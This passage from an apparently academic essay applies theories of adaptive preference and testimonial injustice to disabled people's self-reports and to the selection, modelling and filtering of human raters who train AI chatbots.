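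Critics of welfarism, the view that justice depends on how far people's wants are satisfied, took up the idea because deprived people may want very little. The economist Amartya Sen cited a survey of widows and widowers in India in 1944, after the Great Bengal Famine. The widows suffered more malnutrition and related illness, but only 2.5 per cent of them described their health as "ill" or "indifferent", compared with 48.5 per cent of the widowers. If a government had assigned doctors based on these complaints, most would have gone to the men.

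The philosopher Martha Nussbaum describes severely malnourished women in a desert area of Andhra Pradesh, whose village had no reliable supply of clean water. They had never known other conditions, and before a government consciousness-raising programme arrived, they apparently didn't think theirs were unhealthy or feel angry about their physical situation.

Nussbaum thinks Elster misidentifies what makes a change of preference troubling. An adult who no longer hopes to become the world's best opera singer has adjusted to reality, perhaps without noticing, and is probably better off for it. In her view, such a change is troubling only if someone ends up content without something she ought to want. She therefore relies on a list of central capabilities, which are opportunities essential to a flourishing life, such as being able to eat properly, stay healthy and reason about how to live. When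 theorists work out what everyone is entitled to, they count an ingrained habit of wanting these things but not an equally ingrained habit of not wanting them.

This easily handles the case of the women of Andhra Pradesh, but it gives great power to whoever writes the list. Serene Khader gives a narrower definition in *Adaptation and Women's Empowerment* (2011). A preference is inappropriately adaptive only if it is inconsistent with basic flourishing, if the person formed it in conditions that work against flourishing, and if she would probably give it up after examining it and living in better conditions. The last requirement makes the diagnosis a prediction that can turn out false. If women who have had clean water for a year would rather go back to the old supply, the diagnosis was probably wrong.

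In *Adaptive preferences*, Khader also warns against mistaking a different culture's idea of a good life, or a sensible response to bad conditions, for an adaptive preference. Begon applies Khader's point to Sen's widows. A widow who gives her food to her children may care more about their health than her own, or may expect them to look after her when she is old. In either case, she may understand her own interests.

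### Barnes's reply

Many disabled people say that they have good lives and would not wish their disabilities away. Sceptics reply that these people have adapted to a misfortune. The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes answers them in *Disability and adaptive preference* (2009) and in her book *The Minority Body* (2016). On Nussbaum's account, adaptation is a fault only when what someone has come to prefer is worse than the alternative. So to dismiss a deaf woman's satisfaction as adaptive, a sceptic has to assume that being deaf is worse than hearing, which is the question her testimony was supposed to help settle. Barnes says that this assumption is "precisely what's up for debate", in a passage quoted in Marsh's *What's Wrong with "You Say You're Happy, but ... " Reasoning?* (2019).

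Barnes adds that a sceptic could use the same reasoning to dismiss almost anyone's testimony. The sceptic could say that a gay man is happy being gay, or a woman happy being female, only because they have adapted. In the 1950s most people thought it common sense that being gay was worse than being straight, and Barnes supposes that Europeans in the 1200s thought the same about being female. Majorities have a bad record of judging how well minorities live. Barnes concludes that people who doubt what disabled people say about their own well-being, but would believe other speakers, often commit testimonial injustice in Fricker's sense.

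Marsh is sympathetic but thinks both arguments prove less than they seem to. A sceptic can consistently say that disabled people have adapted to something bad and that gay people haven't, because she doesn't believe that being gay is bad. The argument from past mistakes may also cover more people than Barnes wants. Marsh imagines hermits who have neither the capacity nor the desire for human company and who say that this is just another way of being. Many people would doubt the hermits, even though majorities have misjudged minorities before.

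Marsh also distinguishes between claims that are easily confused. Suppose that Anita, who is deaf, says that she is happy and values being deaf. She is better placed to know this than a stranger who imagines her life as a nightmare. Her experience gives less support to the claim that she would have been no happier as a hearing person, since she has never heard. But a hearing man who says that he would be less happy deaf has the same problem. Marsh finds a claim about disabled people in general the least authoritative, because some disabled people disagree with it. The philosopher Eric Steinhart, for example, writes that his disabilities would not be good in any sense even if all the stigma disappeared.

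Barnes does allow hearers to distrust some preferences. She treats a kidnap victim's attachment to his captor as suspect because it comes from a wrong someone did to him, whereas a disability is a fact about the person herself. Begon doubts that Barnes draws the line in the right place. In her view, deaf or blind people lose central opportunities mostly because of how a society arranges its schools, jobs and streets, while chronic pain can remove such opportunities in any society. She proposes asking instead whether someone has *had* a central opportunity, and she would listen to someone who had tried a thing and rejected it. Nussbaum's theory, by contrast, counts only the preferences of people who already value what is on her list.

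### The disability paradox

Whether disabled people's reports are reliable is partly an empirical question. In *The disability paradox*, Albrecht and Devlieger (1999) held semi-structured interviews with 153 disabled people. Of those with moderate to serious disabilities, 54.3 per cent said that their quality of life was good or excellent. Albrecht and Devlieger call this a paradox because most outsiders would think such lives undesirable. Participants with good and poor quality of life alike explained it by whether they had balanced body, mind and spirit and maintained harmonious relationships.

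The figure still leaves 45.7 per cent who did not call their quality of life good or excellent, and the interviews could not show how the same people would have lived without their disabilities. The gap between disabled people's ratings and outsiders' expectations is stronger evidence. *Facts About Disability and 'Quality of Life'* (Gill, 1999), a fact sheet that the campaign group Not Dead Yet compiled in consultation with Gill, cites a 1994 study of people with high-level quadriplegia, or paralysis of all four limbs. In that study, 86 per cent of them rated their quality of life as average or better, but only 17 per cent of emergency staff thought they would do so if they were paralysed in the same way. A campaign group has reason to pick its most striking numbers, but these were published in a medical journal.

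Doctors were still pessimistic when Iezzoni, Donelan and colleagues surveyed 714 practising doctors in the United States for *Physicians' perceptions of people with disability and their health* (2021). Of those surveyed, 82.4 per cent said that people with significant disability have worse quality of life than non-disabled people. This doesn't strictly contradict Albrecht and Devlieger, because someone's quality of life can be good and still be worse than another person's.

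One explanation for the gap is that disabled people use the scale differently, so that "good" means good for someone in their position. *Residual Cognitive Capacities in Patients With Cognitive Motor Dissociation* reports that people rate their health against others their own age, and answer differently when researchers approach them as patients. But the evidence it reviews suggests that such shifts cannot be the main cause. Outsiders also make a mistake, known as the focusing illusion. When they imagine being disabled, they think about what would change and forget what would stay the same.

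*A Matter of Taste?* studies people living with feeding tubes and the muscle-wasting disease ALS. It argues that, when asked about their quality of life, they reported the good things they still experienced and took their handicaps as given, rather than balancing good against bad. On this reading, their answers are sincere and informative but don't compare life with the disease to life without it.

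Studies that follow the same people over time do not fully support either side. Oswald and Powdthavee (2007), in *Does Happiness Adapt?*, estimated that people who became disabled recovered about 30 to 50 per cent of their lost mental well-being, depending on the severity of the disability. *An investigation of the longitudinal trajectory patterns of health-related quality of life*, a more recent Australian study, cites research in which some people declined over the long term, with steeper falls among those who became disabled when young or old. Marsh mentions a survey of people with locked-in syndrome, who are conscious but almost completely paralysed, in which 58 per cent did not want doctors to resuscitate them if their hearts stopped.

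Many people, then, only partly recover the happiness they lose to disability, though outsiders still overestimate the loss. Neither finding supports a blanket dismissal of disabled people's happiness as "just adaptation". Someone whose mood has recovered is right to say she feels better. Stramondo (2021), in *Bioethics, Adaptive Preferences, and Judging the Quality of a Life with Disability*, argues that on both of the usual accounts of adaptive preference, one based on autonomy and the other on well-being, it would be wrong to claim that disabled people's assessments of their own lives are distorted in general.

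### When a discount is justified

These arguments suggest a test. A hearer may discount a sincere preference if he has evidence, other than the preference itself, that the speaker is badly placed to answer the question, and if he would accept the same kind of evidence against anyone.

Barnes's objection is the reason the evidence must be separate. If a hearer's only evidence that a woman's judgment is faulty is that she likes being deaf, he has assumed his conclusion. The test refers to a particular question because, as Begon points out, a preference can be a good guide to one matter and a poor guide to another. A kidnap victim who doesn't want to be released still has a right to be free, even if he has excellent reasons for staying.

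Marsh argues that disabled people's reports of their own happiness should be treated the same as everyone else's, because the mental processes that help disabled people adapt are at work in everyone. Longer lives, greater wealth and better education have not clearly made people much happier than they were a century ago, and Marsh estimates that about 80 per cent of people have an optimism bias. A sceptic who dismisses disabled people's contentment as adaptation but trusts his own is applying his scepticism selectively. Marsh adds that when the truth is uncertain, a hearer should consider the consequences of being wrong. Disbelief may be painful and disrespectful, while the risk of belief is smaller, namely that an excessively rosy view of disability could lead to disabled people losing money and support.

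Sen's widows are a hard case because they were badly deprived and may also have been reasonable. If an official is deciding whether a widow needs medical care and an examination shows that she is malnourished, he can discount her claim to be well, just as he would discount a rich landowner's on the same evidence. But the examination can't show whether she would rather eat more herself or feed her children, and it would be prejudice to overrule her on that because she is a poor widow and supposedly doesn't know her own mind.

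The official may also have to decide how much food widows are entitled to. Here he should not treat a widow's willingness to go hungry as evidence that she is owed less. Begon's reason is that the widow has never had the chance to be properly fed, which would apply equally to a man who had never had that chance. The official can therefore set her preference aside without calling her irrational.

Now suppose that the widow works as a rater. A user has written that she eats last in her household and often goes hungry. Answer A is advice to demand an equal share, and answer B is advice on which cheap foods would do her the most good. The widow chooses B. If she thinks that hunger does women no harm, medical evidence contradicts her. If she expects the family to beat the user for making demands, she may well know more about the danger than the people who wrote the guidelines. Her click is the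 same in both cases, so a developer that doesn't ask for her reason can only guess at it, probably based on what it already believes about poor widows.

### Treating disagreement as noise

Any method that infers what people want from their choices needs some account of human error, because raters get tired and misread things. The usual account is noisy rationality, also known as Boltzmann rationality. It adds one number, b, to the Bradley–Terry formula that links a reward model's scores to raters' choices:

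P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−b(r_A − r_B)))

As before, r_A and r_B are the scores of the two answers. The number b is the rater's assumed rationality, which here means only how reliably her choices follow the scores. With b = 1, this is the original formula. If answer A scores one point more than B, raising b from 1 to 3 increases the chance that the rater chooses A from 73 to 95 per cent. A rater with b = 0 chooses A half the time, whatever the scores. The formula allows for random slips, which are most common when two answers score nearly the same. But unless b can be negative, the formula can't describe someone who consistently prefers the lower-scoring answer.

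Suppose that hearing parents of deaf babies ask a chatbot for advice, and ten raters each judge ten pairs of answers. In every pair, answer A presents deafness as a defect to correct as early as possible, and answer B presents sign language as an equally good start in life. Eight raters, all hearing, choose A nine times in ten, and the other two, both deaf, choose B nine times in ten. Suppose also, for simplicity, that the score gap, r_A − r_B, is the same in every pair.

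The developer fits one gap for everybody and a separate b, zero or higher, for each rater. The probabilities depend only on b multiplied by the gap, so the developer can set b at 1 for the hearing raters. The best gap is then 2.20, the natural logarithm of 0.9/0.1. Matching the deaf raters' 0.1 would require b = −1. Since b can't be negative, the closest the formula can get is 0.5, at b = 0.

The two deaf raters therefore get b = 0, which treats their answers as coin flips. The formula gives those answers a probability of 0.5 whatever the scores are, so they can't move the scores. The gap of 2.20 is what the developer would have got by hiring only the eight hearing raters. Giving all ten raters the same b would have let the deaf raters' dissent count. A wins 74 per cent of the 100 judgments, so the gap would have been 1.05.

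Another possible fit scores B higher, with b = 1 for the deaf raters and b = 0 for the hearing ones. It would treat 80 answers as coin flips instead of 20, and the log-likelihood, which measures how probable a fit makes the recorded choices, would fall from −39.9 to −62.0. The better fit follows the hearing raters' preferences and treats the deaf raters' answers as random because there are more hearing raters.

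Random answering is a very poor explanation of the deaf raters' choices. Someone answering at random would choose B at least nine times out of ten only about 1 per cent of the time, and two such people would both do it about once in 8,700 attempts. A bored rater who clicks at random also gets a b close to zero, but she will have chosen A about half the time, so telling her apart from the two deaf raters requires looking at the answers themselves.

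A rater who disagrees with the majority about one subject can also be given a low b that applies to every other subject. Suppose that one of the deaf raters judges 100 pairs, and in each pair the majority's answer scores 2.20 higher. She agrees with the majority on 72 of the 80 pairs about other subjects, but on only 2 of the 20 about deafness. She has chosen the higher-scoring answer 74 times, which gives her a b of 0.48. The method therefore treats her as less than half as reliable as the other raters about recipes and tax returns, although her record on those subjects is as good as theirs.

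Allowing b to be negative makes things worse for her. Both deaf raters in the original example would get b = −1, and the method would count each of their choices of B as evidence for A. The recorded choices fit just as well if everyone has b = 1 and the deaf raters have their own scores, with B ahead by 2.20. We can't tell from their choices whether they are reliably wrong, as the first description implies, or reasonably want something else, as the second does. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved more generally in 2018 that we can't work out both what a person wants and how rational she is from her behaviour, even if we always prefer the simplest explanation.

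So the developer has to add an assumption. If it assumes one shared set of scores, it decides in advance that anyone who departs from the majority's view of deafness is making an error, which is the fault Barnes finds in the sceptics. A developer that saw the two raters' records and still kept this assumption would be ignoring evidence, as Solomon did.

The best-known methods for training language models don't estimate b separately for each rater. InstructGPT's training formula and DPO both omit it, which is equivalent to setting it to 1 for everybody. The 2017 experiments on games and robotics used a model in which every rater had the same 10 per cent chance of answering at random. Methods that do make separate estimates come from research on crowdsourcing and on learning from several teachers. Crowd-BT, published by Xi Chen and colleagues in 2013, estimates each worker's reliability along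 with the scores, and can identify workers who are reliably wrong. Rachel Freedman and colleagues, in their 2023 work on "active teacher selection", give each rater her own b and use it to decide whom to ask.

The example therefore describes a danger in certain research methods and is not evidence about how any commercial chatbot was trained. Standard training has its own problem with dissent, because it pools everyone's choices in a single reward model. A developer using a standard formula can also get the same result as b = 0 by removing raters with low competence scores before training.

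### Who decides what counts as a correction

Some researchers would rather train AI systems on what people would want if they were better informed than on what they say they want. In 2004 Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed that a very advanced AI should act on humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition", which is roughly what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish they were. Iason Gabriel's *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020) discusses a more modest version, in which the system does what its user would want if she were rational and informed. The idea is attractive in simple cases. Someone who asks for antibiotics to treat a cold wants to get better, and would stop asking if she knew antibiotics don't work on viruses.

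Nobody can observe the preference a person would have under other conditions, so somebody has to predict it and decide which changes of mind count as learning. Begon reports Nussbaum's example of videos that SEWA, an Indian organisation of self-employed women, made to show women their options. Nussbaum asks what people would think if the videos had instead taught women to hide in the house all day or to believe they were made for physical abuse. Nobody would call the resulting change in women's preferences a correction. Nussbaum infers that people approve of the real videos because they already value self-respect and economic independence, and not only because the videos give women information.

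A defender of informed preferences can answer part of this. A video telling women they were made for abuse would teach them something false, so it wouldn't inform them. The answer works less well for a video that used only facts, such as statistics about street crime, to encourage women to stay at home. Whoever chose the facts would strongly influence what the women came to want.

The same difficulty arises with the deaf raters. A developer might predict that they would choose answer A if they knew what hearing was like. The developer would then also have to ask what the hearing raters would choose if they knew what it was like to grow up deaf and fluent in sign language. Adjusting only one group's preferences in this way treats the groups unequally, even if the prediction is accurate.

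A developer can leave more of the decision to the rater by giving her the missing information and asking again. In 2022, for example, OpenAI researchers trained models to write critiques that helped raters notice flaws in summaries. A rater who changes her answer after reading a critique has corrected herself. If she keeps her answer, the developer has some evidence that ignorance of that point wasn't the reason for it. This won't help when words can't convey what she is missing, as with the experience of hearing. The developer also still chooses what to show her, but she can reject a bad argument, which she can't do when somebody else works out her informed preference.

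Chatbot developers can also infer what users want from their behaviour, such as whether they copy an answer, rephrase the question or come back the next day. Such data are cheap to collect and sometimes reveal what people are too polite or too forgetful to report. Greene and Shmueli (2020), in *Beyond Our Behavior*, criticise this approach in recommender systems, which choose the videos or products people are shown. They argue that a platform commits a kind of testimonial injustice if it relies only on behaviour that users aren't conscious of and gives no weight to their explicit feedback. They say the same of a platform that lets users mark down bad recommendations and then ignores the marks.

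This charge is hasty by Fricker's standard, because a platform that ignores all users' ratings is not prejudiced against any of them. Greene and Shmueli acknowledge that they take liberties with her theory. The charge fits better if a company believes some groups' explanations and looks only at the clicks of others. Their doubts about behavioral evidence are stronger, because the same action can come from many states of mind and designers arrange screens to produce the actions they want. A regular pattern may therefore reflect the screen more than the person. They suggest that platforms ask users what they meant by an action before building a model on it.

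Relying on behaviour also doesn't avoid the problem of adaptive preferences, because people can only choose among the options they have. Sen's widows said that they felt well, and they also gave away their food. An observer who trusted their behaviour over their words would still have concluded that they needed less. A woman who stays indoors because the streets are dangerous behaves just like a woman who loves being at home, and the observer would have to ask her why she stays in.

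## Raters who are never asked, and raters who are removed

Fricker calls it pre-emptive testimonial injustice when prejudice lowers a speaker's credibility so much that nobody asks for her view. Suppose a committee wants to know whether a park is safe at night. It consults the police, shopkeepers and parents, but not the homeless people who sleep there, because its members assume that homeless people are unreliable. The committee hasn't disbelieved anything the homeless people said, but it has still given them less credibility than they deserve. It is unlikely to discover its mistake, because it never hears the evidence that would correct it.

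This answers part of the deflationary view, which holds that people who never worked as raters cannot be victims because they told the developer nothing. A hearer can discount people's word before they give it. But most people have never rated a chatbot's answers, and being left out doesn't by itself make them victims. Someone who was left out is a victim only if she knows something relevant to the developer's question and the developer passed her over because of prejudice or some structural equivalent. For example, a company that sells tax software only in Norway does Peruvians no wrong by leaving them out. But Peruvians suffer a pre-emptive injustice if a company wants to know what they find offensive and asks only Spaniards because it assumes Peruvian workers are careless.

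Removing a rater after she has answered has the same effect on the training data as never hiring her. In both cases, whether she has suffered testimonial injustice depends on why the developer excluded her. It may have done so because of who she is, or because she disagreed with other people, which anyone might do.

### How developers choose a pool

Developers seldom pick raters one by one. They choose a platform, a language and a set of qualifications, and accept whoever qualifies. *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026) reviews 346 papers on data labelling from seven computing conferences between 2020 and 2025, and describes how such choices narrow the pool. Platforms usually design tasks for desktop computers, so people who own only a smartphone can't do many of them. This favours wealthier workers in richer countries. Researchers often call people outside the West "hard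 to reach", but Munir and colleagues think the platforms' restrictions and Western ideas of rigour are more to blame than any shortage of willing participants. Written interfaces also exclude people who can't read, although some projects have let farmers give spoken labels instead.

Developers commonly judge whether a rater is suitable by her past accuracy, her speed and how often she agrees with other raters. A rater who disagreed in her last job may therefore not get the next one. For specialist work, developers look for expertise, but Munir and colleagues report that they usually take this to mean professional certificates rather than relevant experience. The review gives the example of texts that researchers simplify for people with intellectual disabilities. These readers lack the certificates but would judge the texts better than academic and clinical experts, who often overestimate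 how much the readers will understand.

Of the 346 papers, 252 (73 per cent) focus on the global North and 35 (10 per cent) on the global South. The rest cover both, cover a single region such as East Asia, or don't specify. These figures reflect what researchers study, and we can't infer from them where raters live, since companies outsource much of the rating work to poorer countries. The review also covers only leading English-language conferences, which probably raises the North's share.

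Munir and colleagues describe a shift towards having a model propose each label and a person check it. A rater who checks labels is more likely to confirm a plausible suggestion than to do the extra work of disputing it, so she can be hired and still contribute little of her own judgment.

A group can also be missing from a pool even though nobody doubts its members' word. Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025), in *Whose View of Safety?*, set out to recruit an unusually diverse pool, but recruited only men and women. They acknowledge that this simplifies gender, and explain that they needed equal numbers of raters in every demographic group and could not feasibly have recruited them otherwise. The pool excluded everyone who is neither a man nor a woman, but this was because of the number of people available on a recruitment platform. There is no sign of prejudice about non-binary people's ability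 to judge images, though they may still have a complaint about being left out.

### Whether a different pool gives different labels

Leaving people out would matter less if everyone gave the same labels. To test whether they do, researchers need many people to judge the same material and a record of who gave each label. Most datasets keep only a few labels for each item, or only the majority's verdict. In 2023, Lora Aroyo and colleagues published DICES, a dataset that includes many raters' individual labels. In one part of it, 123 raters each judged the safety of the same 350 chatbot conversations on a three-point scale, producing 43,050 labels.

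Rastogi and colleagues extended this approach from conversations to images in their dataset, DIVE. They divided raters into 30 groups by gender, three age bands and five ethnic categories (White, Black, Latinx, South Asian and East Asian). They recruited 23 to 25 people for each group through Prolific, a platform that supplies paid study participants. After they excluded people who failed attention checks, 637 raters remained.

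The raters judged 1,000 pairs of a written prompt and the image an AI system had made from it. Each rater saw about 50 pairs and rated, on a five-point scale, how harmful they found each pair and how harmful they thought other people would find it. Rastogi and colleagues give two totals for the ratings, 35,164 and 31,980. The smaller total probably leaves out the raters who failed the checks, since 637 people judging 50 pairs each would produce about that many ratings. The published dataset keeps the excluded raters, so other researchers can examine who they were.

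To compare two groups, Rastogi and colleagues estimated the probability that a rater from one would give a higher harm score than a rater from the other. A value of 0.5 means no difference.

| Comparison | Harm to self | Harm to others |
|---|---|---|
| Women scoring higher than men | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| Black raters scoring higher than White raters | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| Generation Z (18 to 27) scoring higher than Generation X (44 and over) | 0.503 | 0.502 |

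All these differences are statistically significant but modest, and the one for age is negligible. They shrink when raters are asked what other people would find harmful, which means the groups' predictions are closer together than their own reactions. The predictions could still be wrong, so a developer with few Black raters can't assume that White raters' predictions will make up for the shortage.

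Some narrower groups stood out more. Rastogi and colleagues divided each group's internal agreement by its agreement with everyone else, so a score above 1 means members agree more with one another than with outsiders. Generation Z as a whole scored 1.04, while Black members of Generation Z scored about 1.4 and Black millennials about 1.3. A pool could have the right proportions of young people and of Black people but hardly anyone who was both.

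Rastogi and colleagues also simulated how the make-up of the rater pool would affect decisions. For each pair, they drew five ratings from one group and five from everyone else, averaged each set, and checked whether the averages fell on opposite sides of a harm threshold. They repeated this 100 times and kept the pairs whose verdicts differed in at least half the runs. The South Asian, Latinx and Black groups each flagged between 24 and 28 pairs for bias that the other raters passed as safe. The dataset had 450 such pairs, so replacing the pool with any one of these groups would have reversed the verdict on about one in 17.

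The figure for ordinary images would probably be lower. Rastogi and colleagues took their pairs from a project in which people tried to provoke harmful images, and they prioritized pairs on which trained raters had disagreed. The results also concern only judgments of harm in images. Differences might be larger or smaller when raters compare written answers.

The trained raters, who knew the safety policy, flagged 24 per cent of the pairs by majority vote. They missed many pairs that the DIVE raters found harmful, especially ones showing bias. This may mean that policy training is a poor substitute for experience of prejudice. But Rastogi and colleagues had no demographic information about the trained raters, so they couldn't separate the effect of training from that of background. They also counted the higher of each DIVE rater's two harm scores, which makes the DIVE pool look more sensitive.

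### Why group membership predicts individuals badly

Matthias Orlikowski and colleagues have found that knowing a rater's demographic group does little to help predict how she will label something. In *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (2023), they built models to predict how individual raters would judge toxic comments. Adding components shared by raters with the same demographic characteristics did not significantly improve the predictions. The ecological fallacy is to assume that what is true of a group on average is true of its members. In *Beyond Demographics* (2025), they trained large language models on five labelling tasks. Including demographic information in the training improved the predictions, but mostly because a detailed enough profile can identify a single person, which let the models learn the habits of particular raters.

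These findings and DIVE's can both be true, as a simple example shows. Suppose that 45 per cent of Black people and 31 per cent of White people would call a certain image harmful. If ties count as half, a Black rater has a 0.57 probability of giving a higher score than a White rater, the same as in DIVE. Knowing a rater's race would not change your best guess of her answer, which would be "not harmful" for both groups. But if five raters decided by majority vote, five Black raters would call the image harmful 41 per cent of the time, and five White raters 18 per cent of the time.

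So DIVE gives developers a reason to care who is in the pool, but Orlikowski's work suggests they shouldn't assume that any one rater speaks for her group. A single Black rater among five would be more likely than not to call the image harmless. Developers also can't fill a gap in the pool by telling a language model to answer as a Black woman would. When Rastogi and colleagues tried this with a small model, its scores barely correlated with people's (0.02) without demographic information, and correlated only weakly (0.23) with it. They conclude that the model simulated human ratings poorly overall.

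The weak link between identity and individual labels also limits the charge of injustice. If most disagreement does not follow group lines, a rule that penalises disagreement will mostly penalise people for reasons unrelated to race or gender. Depending on how it works, the rule can still penalise one group more than another.

### Two approaches to screening in 2022

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to train InstructGPT and gave applicants a screening test, which Long Ouyang and colleagues (2022) describe in *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback*. Applicants marked passages as sensitive or not and ranked several outputs by quality. The researchers had done the same tasks and looked for applicants who agreed with them about 75 per cent of the time, though this was a soft cut-off.

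The researchers had good reason to test applicants for agreement with their judgment, since these raters were supposed to extend it. But a test of agreement about what counts as sensitive can't distinguish an applicant who wasn't paying attention from one who recognised an insult that the researchers missed. The paper reports the demographics of only 19 of the people OpenAI hired, and those figures can't show whether some groups failed the test more often than others.

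Some evidence suggests that the screening made little difference to the results. OpenAI used a separate group of raters who had not taken the test to check whether the model suited people outside the original pool. These raters agreed with one another 77 per cent of the time, compared with 73 per cent for the screened raters, and preferred InstructGPT's answers about as often. But they came from the same suppliers, so they may not have differed much from the screened raters.

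Yuntao Bai and colleagues (2022) report in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that Anthropic selected raters that year by reading samples of what they had written to the model, rather than filtering them by agreement. The researchers thought that people who wrote well and held interesting conversations would probably also be good judges of the model's answers. When the researchers later compared their own choices with the raters', the two matched only about 63 per cent of the time, so many of these raters might not have been hired under OpenAI's cut-off.

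Anthropic's approach left more room for dissent, but it judged people by their writing, and Anderson counts good written English among the markers of credibility that are unequally distributed. Anthropic's spot-checks could therefore exclude someone with little schooling even if she agreed with the researchers about everything.

### How a competence score turns dissent into unreliability

Developers can also remove raters after the work is done, using statistics that don't require gold labels. One widely used method is MACE (Multi-Annotator Competence Estimation), which Dirk Hovy and colleagues published in 2013. It gives each rater a competence score between 0 and 1. Researchers usually use the score to give higher-scoring raters more weight when combining labels, but Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Quality and Variation*, note that some have also used it to decide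 whom to exclude.

MACE assumes that every item has one true label, and that a rater either gives that label or is "spamming", picking a label out of habit without regard to the item. Her competence is the probability that she isn't spamming. The algorithm starts with only the raters' labels. It uses the raters' estimated competence to estimate the true labels, uses those estimates to re-estimate the raters' competence, and repeats until the estimates settle.

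Suppose ten raters label 100 conversations as safe or unsafe. Eight of them label the same 20 unsafe and the rest safe. The other two agree about those 20 but also label 20 more unsafe, because these contain a slur that only people from their community recognise.

Because eight raters outweigh two, the algorithm assigns "safe" as the true label for the 20 disputed conversations. Under the model's assumptions, a rater who was paying attention would have given the true label, so the two who answered "unsafe" must have been spamming. The best fit is that each of them ignored a quarter of all the conversations and clicked "unsafe" on those. This would produce 20 wrong answers among the 80 "safe" conversations and none among the 20 unsafe ones, which matches their record exactly. Their competence is therefore 0.75, while each of the other eight raters scores 1.

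If the developer removes the two lowest scorers, the average agreement between pairs of raters, the usual measure of data quality, rises from 93 to 100 per cent, but every remaining rater calls the conversations containing the slur safe. As with the deaf raters whose rationality estimate fell to zero, the model has no way to represent an attentive rater who sees something the majority doesn't.

MACE does have an advantage over counting agreement. Suppose an eleventh rater clicks "safe" every time without reading anything. He matches the algorithm's labels on 80 of the 100 conversations, and so do the two raters who recognised the slur, so a simple count gives all three the same score. MACE gives him a competence of 0, because his answers don't depend on the conversations. If the developer removes only the lowest scorer, it removes the right person, but if it removes the lowest three, it also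 loses the two raters who could have told it about the slur.

### What spam filters remove

Fleisig and colleagues tested whether something like this happens with real raters. They needed datasets that recorded several raters' answers to each question and included responses from known spammers. Such datasets are rare, because most public ones contain no information about spammers, and spammers' responses are often lost over time. Only two of the 22 datasets they considered were suitable. One was the 350-conversation part of DICES, whose creators had marked 19 of the 123 raters (15 per cent) as spammers. The other was a survey of 207 workers on Amazon's crowdwork platform, Mechanical Turk, with 16 questions about their experiences of crowdwork. Its creators had marked 40 of the workers (19 per cent) as spammers.

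Fleisig and colleagues scored all the raters with MACE, with a second method called CrowdTruth, and with a standard measure of inter-rater agreement. They then removed the lowest scorers a few at a time and checked how many spammers this caught and how far the remaining labels moved from the genuine raters' labels.

DICES has 104 genuine raters and 19 spammers, so a filter that removes nobody classifies 85 per cent of the 123 raters correctly. MACE and the agreement measure did better than this only when they removed fewer than 10 per cent of the raters, and they did best at 2 to 4 per cent. Four per cent is about five people, so even at their best these filters left at least 14 spammers in the pool. On the Mechanical Turk survey, none of the methods did better than leaving everyone in.

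Removing more raters generally made the labels less varied and eventually moved their averages away from those of the genuine raters. In the Mechanical Turk survey, the averages changed little until about 5 per cent of the raters were removed, then became steadily less accurate. In DICES, removing raters by their CrowdTruth scores distorted the labels fastest. Fleisig and colleagues recommend removing fewer than 5 per cent of raters based on such scores.

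The filters failed because they rely on a common but mistaken assumption among developers that spammers click at random. All three methods caught random clickers fairly well when Fleisig and colleagues added artificial ones, but most of the real spammers gave answers that looked much like anyone else's. The spammers who did stand out gave unusually uniform answers, perhaps because the quickest way to finish a task is to keep choosing the same option. On a subjective question, someone who always gives the most common answer will agree with other people more often than a careful rater with unusual opinions will.

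These results come from only two datasets, and Fleisig and colleagues acknowledge that the original researchers may have mistaken some genuine raters for spammers. The results also cover only filters that use nothing but the labels. A filter that also used the time people spent on each question might do better.

Developers still need a filter. If 15 to 19 per cent of raters aren't really answering, they can do a lot of damage, including to minorities. Suppose that one genuine rater in ten finds an output offensive, and that 15 per cent of the pool are spammers who always click "fine". The share of objections in the data falls from 10 to 8.5 per cent. This makes the minority look smaller than it is, so its members have reason to want the spammers removed.

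Fleisig and colleagues suggest using other evidence, such as the time a rater spends on the task, her record in earlier jobs, or her answers to test questions that have one clear answer. A test question that asks her to choose the word "blue" from a list doesn't penalise her for her opinions about religion. But she may fail it for innocent reasons, and her earlier record may be poor because previous employers rejected her for disagreeing. A developer that relies on that record repeats those employers' judgment and can't check it.

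The study shows that filters remove people who disagree, whoever they are, but this might still affect one group more than another. Of the raters who saw the image discussed earlier, 45 per cent of Black raters and 31 per cent of White raters called it harmful. If a crude filter removed everyone who gave that answer, a pool of 20 Black and 80 White raters would lose 9 Black raters and about 25 White ones. Most of those removed would be White, and they would be treated just as badly as the Black raters removed for the same opinion. But the Black share of the pool would fall from 20 to about 17 per cent, and nobody left would call the image harmful.

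A developer that filtered its raters without knowing this would have made a mistake about dissent that happened to harm one group more than another. It could check by comparing how often the filter removed members of each group who had passed the attention tests. If it found a clear difference and kept the filter anyway, the charge of structural testimonial injustice would be much stronger.

Munir and colleagues object to the approach behind such filters, which they call the "noisy sensor" fallacy. If ten thermometers in one room give different readings, some must be wrong, and averaging the readings is a sensible way to estimate the temperature. Munir and colleagues argue that developers treat raters like these thermometers, and so mistake real differences of outlook for errors. In Craig's terms, the developer is using its raters as sources of information when they are trying to be informants.

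The criticism is convincing when raters judge whether a joke is offensive, but less convincing when they count the tumours on a scan, because the count has a right answer and raters who disagree can't all be correct. Munir and colleagues draw their conclusion about subjective matters such as safety and identity, but their evidence comes from many kinds of labelling. They classify 99 of the 346 papers as mainly about subjective judgments such as toxicity, and only 29 as mainly about AI alignment or human feedback. The review therefore shows that the noisy-sensor approach has many critics in research on data labelling, but not how often chatbot developers rely on it.

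### What raters keep to themselves

A rater who knows a developer may remove her for disagreeing has a reason not to disagree. In *Tracking Epistemic Violence, Tracking Practices of Silencing* (2011), the philosopher Kristie Dotson describes a similar silence that she calls testimonial smothering, in which a speaker cuts short her own testimony because her audience seems unable or unwilling to understand it. Dotson takes one example from Cassandra Byers Harvin, a black writer. A white woman in a library asked Harvin what she was working on, and Harvin said she was researching how to raise black sons. The woman asked how that was any different from raising white sons, in a tone that suggested Harvin was making something out of nothing. Harvin said she was short of time and ended the conversation.

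Dotson thinks three conditions are usually present in such cases. The testimony is risky for the speaker, because a listener who misunderstands it may do harm. The audience has shown that it is not competent to understand the testimony. This incompetence comes from pernicious ignorance, a consistent gap in knowledge that harms other people. Unlike Fricker's jurors, who heard Tom Robinson and disbelieved him, Harvin's listener never heard what Harvin would have said.

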